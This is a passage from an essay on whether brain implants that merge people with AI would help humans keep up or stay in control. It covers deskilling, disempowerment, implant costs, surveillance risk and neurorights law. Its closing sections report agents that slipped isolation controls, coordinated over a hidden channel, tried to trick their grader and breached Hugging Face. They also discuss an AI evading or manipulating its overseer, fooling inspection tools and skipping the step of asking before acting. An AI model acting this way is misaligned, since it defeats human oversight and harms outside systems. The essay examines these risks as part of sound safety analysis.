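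These are averages over very different tasks, and few experiments tested the AI alone. They also lag behind the technology, because the researchers accepted only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear. The way the review was done gives a better idea of what current systems can do. The three researchers chose the question and wrote the rules for what counted as evidence, and AI agents did most of the rest. The agents screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a "sanity check". An agent built on a different company's model repeated some of the work and agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the final decisions about which papers to include. It found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes for 30 papers.

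Nobody in these experiments had an implant, but knowing when to overrule a better judge is difficult, and a faster link wouldn't give Ruth that knowledge. An advocate might say that a closer connection would solve this by letting her sense how sure the AI was and defer at the right moments. A screen can also show how sure an AI is, though, and in the 2024 analysis this made no significant difference.

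### Losing the skill to check

Someone who relies on AI may also become worse at the job. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22% a few months after.

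This study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so busier clinics or a different mix of patients may explain some of the drop. A randomised study by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, also from 2025, found something similar among Turkish school students learning mathematics. Those who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems, but scored 17% lower than other students in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

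AI can also make people more skilled. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which researchers extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four elite grandmasters, who then did better on their own. But the grandmasters learned these concepts through lessons and had to do the thinking themselves. Tools that save people effort seldom work that way. The new analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues can't show how well people keep their skills over the long run.

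Ruth's five hours of good judgment may depend on the other 95 hours of work. She knows which results to distrust because she has spent years producing results. If the AI does that work for a decade, her judgment may get worse, which would give her institute another reason to cut her five hours.

### Growing more brain

If the trouble is a fixed human brain, perhaps people could enlarge it. Kenta Kitamura models this in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*. Organoids are small pieces of tissue that scientists grow from stem cells, in this case brain tissue. The model gives the natural brain a fixed capacity and assumes that AI grows exponentially:

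AI capacity at time t = starting capacity × e^(kt), with k above zero

Kitamura then assumes that any processing that decides whether a person truly consents to something must happen in her own brain. Her brain therefore limits how much she can genuinely decide, however powerful the machine connected to it, so at some point an interface alone falls behind AI. Organoids can keep up because, in his model, Kitamura counts them as part of her brain and sets no limit on their size. But he also assumes that the risk to her identity rises as they grow, so he prefers to combine organoids with an interface, which requires less tissue for the same total capacity.

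The model contains no data, and its conclusions follow almost directly from its assumptions. Kitamura acknowledges that it also leaves out how quickly anyone could develop the technology. If AI capability doubled every year and capacity rose in proportion to tissue, after ten years Ruth would need about a thousand brains' worth of tissue, which would weigh more than a tonne. A combined system would need less, but if her capacity to consent had to keep growing, the tissue would have to grow too.

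The model's oddest assumption is that decisions made in new tissue are Ruth's while decisions made in a machine are not. A tonne of laboratory-grown neurons attached to her original brain might want something quite different from what she wants. The model avoids the bottleneck only if the organoid's decisions count as Ruth's own.

### Would institutions need merged people?

If Ruth is slow, she might lose her job. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that if this happened to nearly everyone, people would lose far more than their wages. They argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. States educate people because they need taxpayers. They also need police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Companies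 need customers with money, and most customers earn theirs by working. Pay for labour has made up around 60% of US economic output for over a century.

If AI did the work, all of these ties would weaken together. The nearest precedent is what political scientists call a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income. It needs less from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. Competition could bring this about without anyone planning it. A company that insists on close human supervision loses business to one that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous but no longer control anything. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

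If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people could eat. They would depend on the state for that income, but redistribution wouldn't make the state depend on them again.

Merging would keep institutions dependent on people only if human-AI pairs did something that AI systems couldn't do more cheaply alone. In Musk's plan, billions of these pairs would go on working and paying taxes, so institutions would still need people. But if the AI half does everything useful, Ruth's employer needs only that half and is paying for her brain unnecessarily.

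She would have more bargaining power if the law tied each AI to one person, so that nobody could use it without her consent. But that would be a kind of ownership, and she could own an AI on a distant server just as well. Even ownership may not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocrats, who entered the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

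Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that this account leaves out politics. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the decline, and that they picture a society sliding into catastrophe with hardly any opposition. People who expect to lose their place may organise well before AI can replace them. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

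History supports Jedlička on this point, and Kulveit and colleagues also think people can still intervene. But a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, and automated police would make a revolt harder, so resistance is most likely to work early, when the danger is hardest to see.

### Setting the goals

Defenders of the human role can point out that choosing a goal takes far less information than achieving it. Picking one of 1,024 possible research programmes takes 10 bits, roughly what a person can process in a second. Suppose Ruth needs three minutes to tell the AI what she wants from the 100-hour study, and the AI does everything else. Together they finish in nine minutes, compared with six for the AI alone, and few customers would get rid of her to save three minutes.

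But to choose well, Ruth would have to read all 1,024 proposals, which she can't do in three minutes, so the AI gives her a shortlist of eight. Her choice then supplies only 3 of the 10 bits needed to pick one proposal from 1,024, and the AI supplies the other 7. Whether she is still setting the goal depends on whether the AI left out anything she would have wanted. The better this defence works, the less reason she has to merge, because she can state a goal in three minutes by talking.

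People may also want human decisions for their own sake. They still watch grandmasters play, although a phone could beat both players. A patient may want a doctor to make the final decision, and a defendant may want a jury of people. These preferences could preserve many human roles as long as the people who hold them have money or votes, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose that influence. These preferences also don't obviously favour merged people. Chess tournaments for humans ban engines, so they would exclude a player with an engine in her head.

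Where preferences aren't enough, the law could require a human decision. Kulveit and colleagues include such rules among their proposals, but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps, since companies have more reason to evade a rule the more it costs them. A law requiring Ruth's five hours would make each study take about 50 times as long as it would in a country without the law. An institute could also comply nominally by having her sign each plan after five seconds. Such rules would work best if most countries adopted them, and for rare, important decisions, where adding five hours matters little.

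### Replacing the slow part

The last reply is to get rid of the biological brain, which Chalmers thinks people would have to do to keep up. Suppose every artificial part works 1,000 times faster than the tissue it replaces, and Ruth's thinking passes through each part of her brain in turn. Replacing half of her brain would cut her five hours to two and a half. Replacing 90% would leave about half an hour. With 98% replaced, her share would take about six minutes, and the pair would still need twice as long as the AI alone. At every stage, the tissue she had kept would cause nearly all of her remaining delay, so she would always have a competitive reason to replace more.

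Ruth might therefore not survive the changes she'd need to stay useful. Competition would push her to replace her whole brain quickly. If she is essentially a living brain, she wouldn't survive that at any speed, and if Weber is right, the speed alone could kill her.

Speed alone wouldn't make anyone need Ruth either. Robin Hanson, whose work Kulveit and colleagues summarise, imagines an economy of uploaded people who run far too fast for ordinary humans to compete with. Because of competition, most of these uploads are short-lived copies of a few extraordinarily productive individuals. Ruth is a good malaria biologist, but an employer who could copy anyone would probably choose someone more productive.

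## Would augmentation divide humans from one another?

Merging can remove the rivalry with AI only for the people who merge. Some of Ruth's colleagues won't be able to pay for an implant, and others won't want one. Those who get one will depend on the company that updates it and can switch it off. Merging is meant to prevent a split between humans and machines, but it could divide rich from poor, people who accept augmentation from people who refuse it, and users of implants from the companies that control them.

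### Will implants get cheap?

Kurzweil argues that augmentation won't divide rich from poor for long, because innovation drives prices down and everyone soon gets what only the wealthy could buy at first. The Humanist's *Can Humanism Survive the Coming Transhumanist Revolution?* cites the smartphone as an example. Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, and about seven years later nearly one in five people in sub-Saharan Africa had a smartphone. The article predicted that more than half would have one by 2017. That was too optimistic. According to the mobile operators' association GSMA, smartphones made up only about a third of the region's mobile connections that year and about half in 2022. Still, fifteen years is very quick for such a complicated machine to spread so far.

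An implant is only partly a piece of electronics, though. Here are some invented but not outlandish figures for Ruth:

| Cost over ten years | At first | After the device's price has fallen 30% a year for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Device | $30,000 | about $850 |
| Operation and hospital stay | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Check-ups, software and repairs | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $75,000 | about $46,000 |

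The device has become 97% cheaper, but the total cost has fallen by only 39%. If the implant wears out after ten years, Ruth has to pay for another brain operation, which she wouldn't need to replace a phone.

Surgery might get cheaper too. Musk wants robots to do almost all of it, which would save surgeons' time, but patients would still need scans, an operating theatre, and treatment if the wound became infected. The cochlear implant is a better precedent than the phone. American regulators approved the first one in 1984, and more than forty years later an implant with surgery still costs tens of thousands of dollars in the United States. Only a few companies make them, for a fairly small market, so the price of a device that everybody wanted might fall further. A device that needs no surgery, such as the earbuds Ball hopes for, could become cheap and common, as smartphones did. Kurzweil's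 reply is therefore more convincing for such devices than for implants, which join people to machines more closely.

Even when prices fall, who gets the device first can matter. Suppose an implant lets its owner's savings grow 10% a year while everyone else's grow 3%. If Ruth gets hers ten years before a colleague with the same savings, she will have nearly twice as much as he does by the time he can afford one. His implant may also connect to a cheaper and weaker AI. Phones have this problem too, but it matters more with an implant because the implant does part of its owner's thinking.

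*Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay in favour of brain interfaces for patients, warns that wealthy people in rich countries may get AI-assisted implants while others get minimal care. It recommends public funding and prices that reflect the long-term benefit to society. Governments have good reasons to pay for a device that lets a paralysed woman speak. It is less obvious that they would pay to improve Ruth's memory, unless everyone else already had a better one.

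### From choice to pressure

In a November 2021 Pew Research Center survey of 10,260 US adults, about 78% said they wouldn't want a computer chip in their brain that would let them process information far more quickly and accurately, and 20% said they would. Asked about widespread use, 56% thought it would be bad for society and 13% thought it would be good. About six in ten said the implants would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off. Respondents had nothing to lose by saying no. The survey also predates ChatGPT and Neuralink's first human patient, so opinion may have changed since.

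Suppose Ruth and a colleague, Daniel, are competing for one job, and each has a 50% chance. If only Ruth gets an implant, her chance rises to 80% and his falls to 20%. If Daniel then gets one, they are back at 50% each. Each has a better chance with an implant, whatever the other does. But once both have one, they have had brain surgery without improving their odds, and both might have preferred a world without implants. Their institute may still gain, and so may children with malaria if the implants speed up the vaccine. So the surgery needn't be a waste, but we can't conclude that people wanted implants just because they all chose them.

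Militaries can apply this pressure more directly. In the early 2000s the US Air Force gave pilots on long missions dextroamphetamine, a stimulant, to keep them awake. The consent form described taking it as voluntary, but added that a commander could find a pilot who declined unfit to fly the mission. Refusing could therefore hurt a pilot's career, though the drug itself wore off by the next day.

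*Superintelligence, Superintimate* makes a similar prediction about employers, insurers and governments. They might reward people for wearing devices that monitor their brains, supposedly for safety or productivity, until such access seemed normal. An insurer that gives a discount to drivers who wear a monitor is charging other drivers extra. According to Smedley, UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology warns against monitoring productivity at work and stresses explicit consent. Requiring consent protects Daniel from secret monitoring, but he will agree to be monitored if his job depends on it.

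The researcher Hugo de Garis predicted a violent version of this split in *The Artilect War* (2005). His "Cosmists" want to build machines with godlike intelligence, which he calls artilects, and his "Terrans" would go to war to stop them. He thought this dispute would dominate the century's politics and could kill billions of people. A third group, the "Cyborgists", want to become artilects by adding artificial parts to their brains. This is roughly Musk's plan, but de Garis didn't expect it to settle the dispute. He thought the artificial part of a cyborg's brain would come to dwarf the human part, so the Terrans would fear cyborgs as much as machines.

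De Garis's war is speculation, and people have absorbed many divisive technologies without fighting over them. But his Cyborgists are a problem for anyone who hopes merging will remove the conflict, because a person who fears artificial minds has no reason to feel safer when one of them used to be human. If Pew's figures held up, the Terrans in a democracy could vote to ban implants without a war. The Cyborgists would then warn that rival countries were going ahead, and governments would face the same pressure that Daniel feels at work.

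### When the maker leaves

The third division, between users and owners, has already hurt people. Second Sight, a Californian company, sold the Argus II, an implant for people blinded by a retinal disease. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to electrodes on the retina, producing flashes of light that could help users find a doorway or a kerb. More than 350 people received the company's retinal implants. In 2022 the journalists Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* that Second Sight had stopped making the implants in 2019 and come close to bankruptcy the following year. It had laid off most of its staff, and users could no longer count on repairs or replacements.

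One user, Barbara Campbell, was in a New York subway station some years earlier when her implant beeped a few times and shut down for good. It is still in her eye. Another, Ross Doerr, needed a brain scan to rule out a tumour, and his doctors couldn't get the company to tell them how to scan him safely.

Second Sight's users lost their implants' crude form of sight because the company ran short of money, not because anyone there set out to control them. The maker of Patient 6's seizure monitor ran short of money too. Second Sight's users had lived without that sight before, but Ruth could lose abilities she had relied on for ten years and built her job around.

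A financially healthy company could also take advantage of her. Before the operation, makers have to compete for her. Afterwards, switching to another maker means a second operation, which costs $25,000 by the figures above. Her maker could therefore charge her up to $25,000 more than its rivals without making it worthwhile for her to leave, and even more if she dreaded the surgery.

This is a problem for Musk's hope that billions of human-AI pairs would keep power spread out. If three companies could update all the implants, those companies, and anyone who hacked them, would have far more power than any of the pairs. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* calls for makers to log every update to a device's decoding or stimulation, let independent auditors inspect it, and make it reversible. It also calls for users to be able to turn the device on and off themselves. These rules would help Ruth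 a lot while the company existed. If it went bankrupt, someone else would need the money, spare parts and code to keep her implant running.

### Could a government use implants to stay in power for ever?

Dictators fall partly because they can't tell who secretly opposes them. Rafferty (2020), in *A new x-risk factor*, argues that brain-computer interfaces could remove this weakness. A government might use a device that reads brain activity to detect disloyal thoughts before anyone acted on them. With a device that alters brain activity, it might punish those thoughts with pain or stop citizens from feeling anger at the state. A government with that power wouldn't have to conquer the world to survive, because its people could see better lives abroad without being tempted by them.

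Rafferty estimates the risk for the next hundred years by multiplying five probabilities:

- 70% that the technology is developed and becomes popular
- 30% that some governments use it to control their people
- 5% that this kind of rule spreads worldwide
- 90% that it then reaches everyone
- 90% that it lasts indefinitely

The product is about 0.85%, which Rafferty compares with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of roughly 0.1% for existential catastrophe from nuclear war. Rafferty calls these inputs conservative, but 90% is a strange lower bound for something that has never happened. If the last two inputs are each 50%, the product drops to about 0.26%.

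The more interesting part of the argument is about what happens over many centuries. Suppose a free country has a 10% chance of becoming a dictatorship each century, and a dictatorship has a 20% chance of becoming free. In the long run, the share of countries that are free settles at

20 / (10 + 20) = two thirds

If implants make dictatorships permanent, the 20% falls to zero, and so does the long-run share of free countries, though it would take about 650 years for half of them to fall.

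Readers who replied to Rafferty pointed out that free countries could protect themselves in the same way. Soldiers might swear to uphold the constitution while an open, trusted brain scan confirmed that they meant it. If neither kind of country changed, the balance between them would stay where it was when the technology arrived. National leaders might also use such scans to prove that they weren't secretly breaking a weapons treaty. These uses seem as far off as the frightening ones, and would require people to trust whoever ran the scanner.

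Another objection is that mind-reading of this kind may be harder to build than very capable AI. Signals from the eye are arranged in much the same way in everyone, but each brain develops its own way of representing a complicated thought, such as a doubt about the president. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes a system by Jerry Tang and colleagues that worked out the rough content of stories from brain scans. It needed long training on each person and failed when that person deliberately thought about something else. A more recent Stanford implant that decodes inner speech starts only when the user silently thinks a passphrase. A dictator would leave out the passphrase, and the next decoder may need less cooperation, but today someone who resists has a decent chance of keeping her thoughts private. A government with strong AI could also learn a great deal about her from her phone.

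A government that wanted to control people through implants would first have to implant them. Rafferty imagines a government that controls about a fifth of its population. In a country of fifty million, that is ten million people, and at a thousand operations a day, implanting them all would take about twenty-seven years. A dictator could do it much faster if people had already bought implants for their own reasons, because he would then need only the passwords. The danger therefore depends a good deal on how many people feel they have to get an implant for their jobs.

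Rulers also die, and their officials plot against them. A dictator could put implants in the officials too, but somebody has to control the implants, and that person can change his mind or lose control of them to a rival. Permanent rule therefore seems less likely than Rafferty suggests, though even a few decades of such rule would be bad.

### What the law covers

In 2021 Chile became the first country to put protection for the brain in its constitution. The amendment requires the law to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete the brain data that its headset had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment. The headset only recorded, so the court didn't have to decide what a company may do with a device that stimulates the brain. The amendment's phrase "brain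 activity" looks broad enough to cover such a device.

American states have mostly protected data. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* counts five state laws, passed by Colorado and California in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026. Delaware's governor signed a sixth on 2 September 2026. From January 2027, companies there will need opt-in consent to process people's neural data, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026). Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) considers Montana's law the most extensive in force early that year, because it requires separate express consent for collection, marketing, research and other uses.

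Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* explains that states define neural data differently. Connecticut counts only measurements of the central nervous system, so its definition excludes data from a wristband that picks up nerve signals in the arm, while California's includes it. Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation, a group that campaigns for these laws, told KFF Health News that those in Colorado, California and Montana are meant to protect the data and don't regulate any AI that uses it. This is a bigger gap, because a company could comply fully with all three laws while its AI changed Ruth's mood.

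Vermont is the exception. Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises rights to protection from "unauthorized access to or manipulation of an individual's brain activity" and from unauthorised changes to mental functions critical to personality. These rights plainly cover write access, but the act defines none of these terms and sets no penalties. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) lists the bill among those that would have let individuals sue, but the final version doesn't let them. A 2025 Vermont General Assembly bill defined "consciousness bypass" as stimulation that manipulates someone's brain activity without their awareness. The 2026 act leaves that out and directs an advisory council to propose definitions by January 2027.

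The United States has no federal law on neural data. The *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025*, or MIND Act, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study the subject and report within a year, but it was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025*. The bill defines neurotechnology to include devices that stimulate or alter the nervous system, so the study could cover devices that write to the brain, but the bill wouldn't restrict them.

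UNESCO's recommendation, which its member states adopted in November 2025, has the widest scope. According to the UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026), it covers devices that influence the nervous system as well as those that measure it. Smedley reports that it advises against non-therapeutic use in children and calls for stricter rules on products that influence behaviour or encourage addiction. But Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes that the recommendation isn't legally binding.

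The closest thing to a binding rule on AI that writes to the brain is in laws about other subjects. Medical regulators have to approve a brain stimulator before a company can sell it as a treatment, even if its software adjusts the stimulation by itself. They check that it is safe and treats the illness. Those checks are valuable, but they don't settle whose purposes an AI in a healthy person's head should serve. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through techniques they aren't conscious of, and its preamble mentions that machine-brain interfaces could make this easier. The ban applies only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An implant that slowly made Ruth more relaxed about experiments on monkeys might well be legal, since she would be sleeping better and harm to the monkeys wouldn't count under the ban.

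## Can merging replace alignment and oversight of AI?

Merging appeals to people who expect alignment and oversight to fail. They fear that a separate AI might pursue an aim nobody gave it and act too fast, or in ways too complicated, for anyone to check. Something like this happened on a small scale in summer 2026.

### A missed warning

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems got around their isolation controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had separate tasks but found a way to leave one another messages, and began to share discoveries and divide up the work. An outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, found that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned channel and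 that agents spent days trying to trick the program that scored their answers (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents gained nothing because OpenAI's version of the program didn't run the check they were trying to defeat.

People had several chances to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. One team noticed the messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't realise how significant the messages were. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI now says safeguards must work at the speed of the agents, and that the abilities of its then-unreleased Astra model are a further reason to strengthen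 them.

The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and their tests asked them to break into software, so the incident doesn't show how AI systems usually behave. It supports Pugnet's view that controlling AI from outside is hard, but offers much less support for his remedy. The agents wrote out their reasoning in English, and one noted that its actions were arguably unauthorised, then carried on. Anyone who read that on a screen would have understood it, so a faster link to their brain wouldn't have made it clearer.

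The difficulty was the volume of reading. Checking 1,200 agents for one minute each takes 20 hours, and a checker whose implant doubled their speed would still need 10 hours. Other AI systems can read that much in time, so OpenAI is devoting more computing power to automated monitoring, which people must then be able to trust.

### What an interface could be for

In *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* (2021), the philosopher Robert Long divides proposals for using BCIs into enhancement, merging and "alignment aid". Enhancement would help indirectly, by making alignment researchers cleverer. Alignment aid would use brain recordings to improve how developers train AI.

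Enhancement and merging both need devices that can write to the brain as well as read it, and Long thinks they would probably require breakthroughs in materials and surgery. Alignment aid only needs to read the brain, so equipment that stays outside the skull might be enough. For example, a few hundred volunteers could each wear a recording cap for an afternoon.

No implant has yet made a healthy person more intelligent. If one did, the people building more powerful AI could buy it too. niplav expects the benefits and harms to cancel out unless the device also made people wiser.

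Merging promises more, but an engineer trying to build a safe merge wouldn't know what to build. niplav argues that most proposals amount to faster interaction between a person and a computer. An implant might let Ruth do safety work faster, such as rating an AI's answers or inspecting its internal workings, but she could do all of the same work at a keyboard. Speed can be valuable, but it won't help much if nobody knows what kind of interaction makes an AI safe.

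### Why an AI might want to get rid of Ruth

Suppose Ruth's AI has learned to finish vaccine trials as early as possible and has no other goal. She can veto its plans, and does so when they use too many monkeys. If a plan would save 100 days and there is a 20% chance that she will block it, the AI can expect to save 80. If it could spend 5 days making sure she never objected, it could expect to save 95. It therefore has a reason to get around her, even though it isn't hostile to her.

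An AI would have the same reason if it single-mindedly pursued almost any goal that Ruth didn't share. niplav concludes that merging can help only if the AI is already aligned or isn't a system that maximises a goal.

The AI might manage this without write access. It could persuade Ruth, or hide one bad plan among hundreds of good ones. niplav describes a stranger possibility, in which an AI knows which tools she uses to inspect it and changes its own workings so that the tools mislead her. For example, she might see signs that it was suffering and lift its restrictions.

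Write access to the brain would make manipulation much easier. People get a lifetime of practice at dealing with others who try to persuade them, as their ancestors did, but evolution didn't prepare the brain for an opponent that can stimulate its neurons. Restricting the device to a few brain areas would make it less useful and give only limited protection, because those areas are connected to the rest of the brain.

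An AI with write access might not need to remove Ruth. It could instead change what she wanted, like Russell's click-seeking algorithm. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of ways to deal with AI that matches people across most tasks, warns that a machine might do this directly to people's brains. Ruth would then keep approving the AI's plans, and an inspector would still find a human in charge.

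This argument is strongest for an AI that always does whatever best serves a fixed goal, and current systems are less consistent than that. According to OpenAI, some agents in the July incident stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering things that might be useful to the group. A less consistent system may have less of a drive to get rid of Ruth. But those agents broke out without being told to, so their inconsistency wasn't much protection.

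### Could the connection do the aligning?

An advocate of merging can reply that the AI doesn't have to be aligned beforehand, because the connection could align it. Suppose Ruth gets her AI when it is no more capable than a spell checker, and it improves only by learning from her. It shows her each step before taking it, and the implant picks up her reaction, including small doubts she would never bother to type. By the time the AI could hurt anyone, a person with human values would have corrected it for years, in situations no designer had thought of.

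niplav also sees a possible benefit here. Someone with a direct connection might be able to follow the AI's thinking as it happened and catch a bad line of thought early. She might even do all the long-range planning herself, so that the AI never formed a long-term plan of its own.

I know of no argument that rules this out, but it isn't how companies build AI. They train a model on enormous amounts of text and sell it to millions of people, so Ruth's implant would probably connect her to an AI that already had its own aims. A company whose AI left all the planning to her would also lose business to one whose AI didn't. And she could correct only the mistakes she noticed.

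Better mind-reading could even make the AI less willing to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues worked out when a machine has a reason to let a person stop it. Let U be how much Ruth would value the result of a plan. If she blocks every plan with a negative value and allows the rest, an AI that wants what she wants gains this much by asking her first:

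gain from asking = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

E means the average over everything the AI thinks possible. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that she would value the plan at +10 and a 40% chance at −10. If it goes ahead without asking, it can expect 6 − 4 = 2. If it asks and respects her veto, she will stop the plan in the bad case, so it can expect 6, which is 4 more.

Now suppose years of brain recordings have made the AI 99% sure that she would like the plan. Going ahead is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9, so the AI won't ask if the burden of asking exceeds 0.1. This is a problem only if the AI has misread her, because it will then be confidently wrong and no longer check with the person who could correct it.

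Even the cautious AI in the first case asks only because it wants what Ruth wants. The AI that just wants to finish trials early would gain nothing by asking her. So a well-meaning AI can learn a great deal about Ruth through a connection, but the connection doesn't by itself make an AI well-meaning. If someone did find a way to instil good aims through an implant, that would be a breakthrough in alignment, and other people could probably use the resulting AI without an implant.

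### Brain recordings as training data

Alignment aid keeps the idea of learning from the brain and drops the merger. Long describes three versions:

- An AI that learns to imitate people's writing could also learn to imitate the brain activity behind it, so that it reached the same sentence by a more human route.
- When people judge an AI's answers, brain recordings could add detail about how they reacted to a simple yes or no.
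- An AI that tries to work out what people value could use their brain activity as evidence, along with what they say and do.

The second version is the easiest to put numbers on. Suppose Ruth presses a button every ten seconds to say whether she approves of what an AI is doing. In half an hour she gives 180 answers, which convey at most 180 bits. Suppose instead that a cap reads her reaction once a second, with no effort on her part, and is right 80% of the time. By the formula for the information transfer rate, each reading conveys 0.28 bits, so 1,800 readings convey about 500 bits if each captures a fresh reaction. But if she spent the half hour typing her opinion at 40 words a minute, she would convey roughly 7,000 bits by Shannon's estimate.

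Brain signals can already train simple machines. In 2016 Thorsten Zander and colleagues had people watch a cursor jump around a grid while a cap recorded their brain activity. Their brains responded differently to jumps towards a target than to jumps away from it, and a program used those responses to steer the cursor to the target. The participants didn't know they were influencing it. In 2017 Andres Salazar-Gomez and colleagues built a robot that sorted objects into two bins and changed its choice when an observer's brain signals suggested it had made a mistake.

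These people could see at a glance whether the machine was right, but overseers most need help when they can't. If an AI's vaccine design has a flaw that Ruth would need a month to find, her brain won't react to it in the first second.

The signals also need interpreting. A decoder can only learn which pattern means disgust from examples in which Ruth has reported feeling it, so researchers would have trouble showing that its readings were more accurate than her reports. Long leaves open whether brain data would be much better than asking people to rate answers from one to ten. In 2021, the safety researchers he spoke to knew of no work using facial expressions, pupil size or heart rate, although these are much easier to record. One reason was that research with text was cheaper and looked more promising.

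AI systems may not need to know more about what people want. In the discussion *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?*, niplav argues that the hard part of alignment is aiming an AI's thinking at anything in particular, not getting it to understand human values. The OpenAI agent that called its own action arguably unauthorised is a good example, because it had a fair idea of what people would think and went ahead anyway.

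A supporter of using neural data can answer that training should make an AI care about disapproval as well as predict it. OpenAI found that one training run had reinforced some of the agents' cheating, which may have made them more likely to cheat later. If the reward had fallen whenever a human observer felt uneasy, the agents might have learned to stop. But someone would have had to watch a great many attempts, and the agents might have learned to cheat where nobody was looking.

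Specialists interested in neurotechnology for alignment aren't very optimistic about it. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a two-hour meeting at which 16 researchers sorted ideas in the field into six groups and ranked them. They thought the approaches most likely to help alignment were also the least feasible and the slowest to develop. The closest of the six to merging was "cyborgism", which would interleave human and AI thinking, but they expected it to be slow and difficult without being especially useful. This is weak evidence, but there isn't much better. Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 5*, from another 2023 workshop, lists too little human data and a lack of testable hypotheses among the field's problems.

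Engineers can connect brain data to AI in simpler ways. MIT Media Lab has released software that lets an AI agent consult data about its user's state of mind, often in real time. That might make the agent more considerate when Ruth is tired, but looking up her data doesn't train its aims.

### A sympathetic survey

Sotala and Yampolskiy viewed merging with machines more favourably than many people who worry about AI do. Their survey covers proposals from banning AI research to confining an AI in a virtual world. They listed merging among the most promising for the medium term, along with regulation, confinement, AI that only answers questions, and AI deliberately given weaknesses in its motivation. For the long term, they preferred AI that learns human values or is built like a human mind.

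Their reasons give Musk little support. They rated uploading the most highly of the enhancements, partly because the brain of someone still partly biological would hold her back. They imagined uploading a research team and running it much faster than ordinary people, which would give it time to work out how to make AI safe. They said the team would have to be extremely trustworthy, because it might become tremendously powerful.

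They also thought merging would affect people's values differently depending on what the brain was joined to. Someone who extended her brain with parts that worked the same way might stay roughly human, but she might end up with "cyborg values" if she connected it to very different software. Today's AI systems are much closer to that kind of software than to brain-like parts.

They were also unsure whether uploading would come before human-level AI. They cited Yudkowsky's argument that it is much easier to learn the principles of aerodynamics and build a Boeing 747 than to enlarge a living bird until it can carry passengers. In favor of uploading coming first, they suggested that someone who knows nothing about architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one. So far, AI development is well ahead, since companies have built AI systems that outperform people at many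 tasks and nobody has uploaded a person.

Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that uploading might reduce AI's early advantages and so give other measures time to work, but probably isn't a sufficient solution. They think people will, in the long run, need AI that is safe even when it acts freely, so even on this favorable account, merging would not replace alignment.

They are equally critical of oversight, and report an apparent consensus that outside restrictions could buy time with weaker systems but would be useless against a true superintelligence. One proposal would have people check an AI slightly cleverer than themselves, which would check another slightly cleverer than itself, and so on. A single failed link could break the chain. With twenty links, each 98% reliable, the chain would hold only about two-thirds of the time.

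Imperfect supervision can work better than this suggests. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model that made many mistakes. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, which was far better than the weaker model but worse than GPT-4 could do when trained on correct answers. But a superintelligence might try to deceive its supervisor, which GPT-4 wasn't doing in this experiment.

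### Brain surgery to survive

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell remarks that if we need brain surgery just to survive a threat from our own technology, we may have made a mistake somewhere along the way. Companies are choosing to build superintelligence, and they could build something else or build it later. Russell wants them to build machines that try to satisfy human preferences but remain unsure what those preferences are, like the cautious AI that asks Ruth first.

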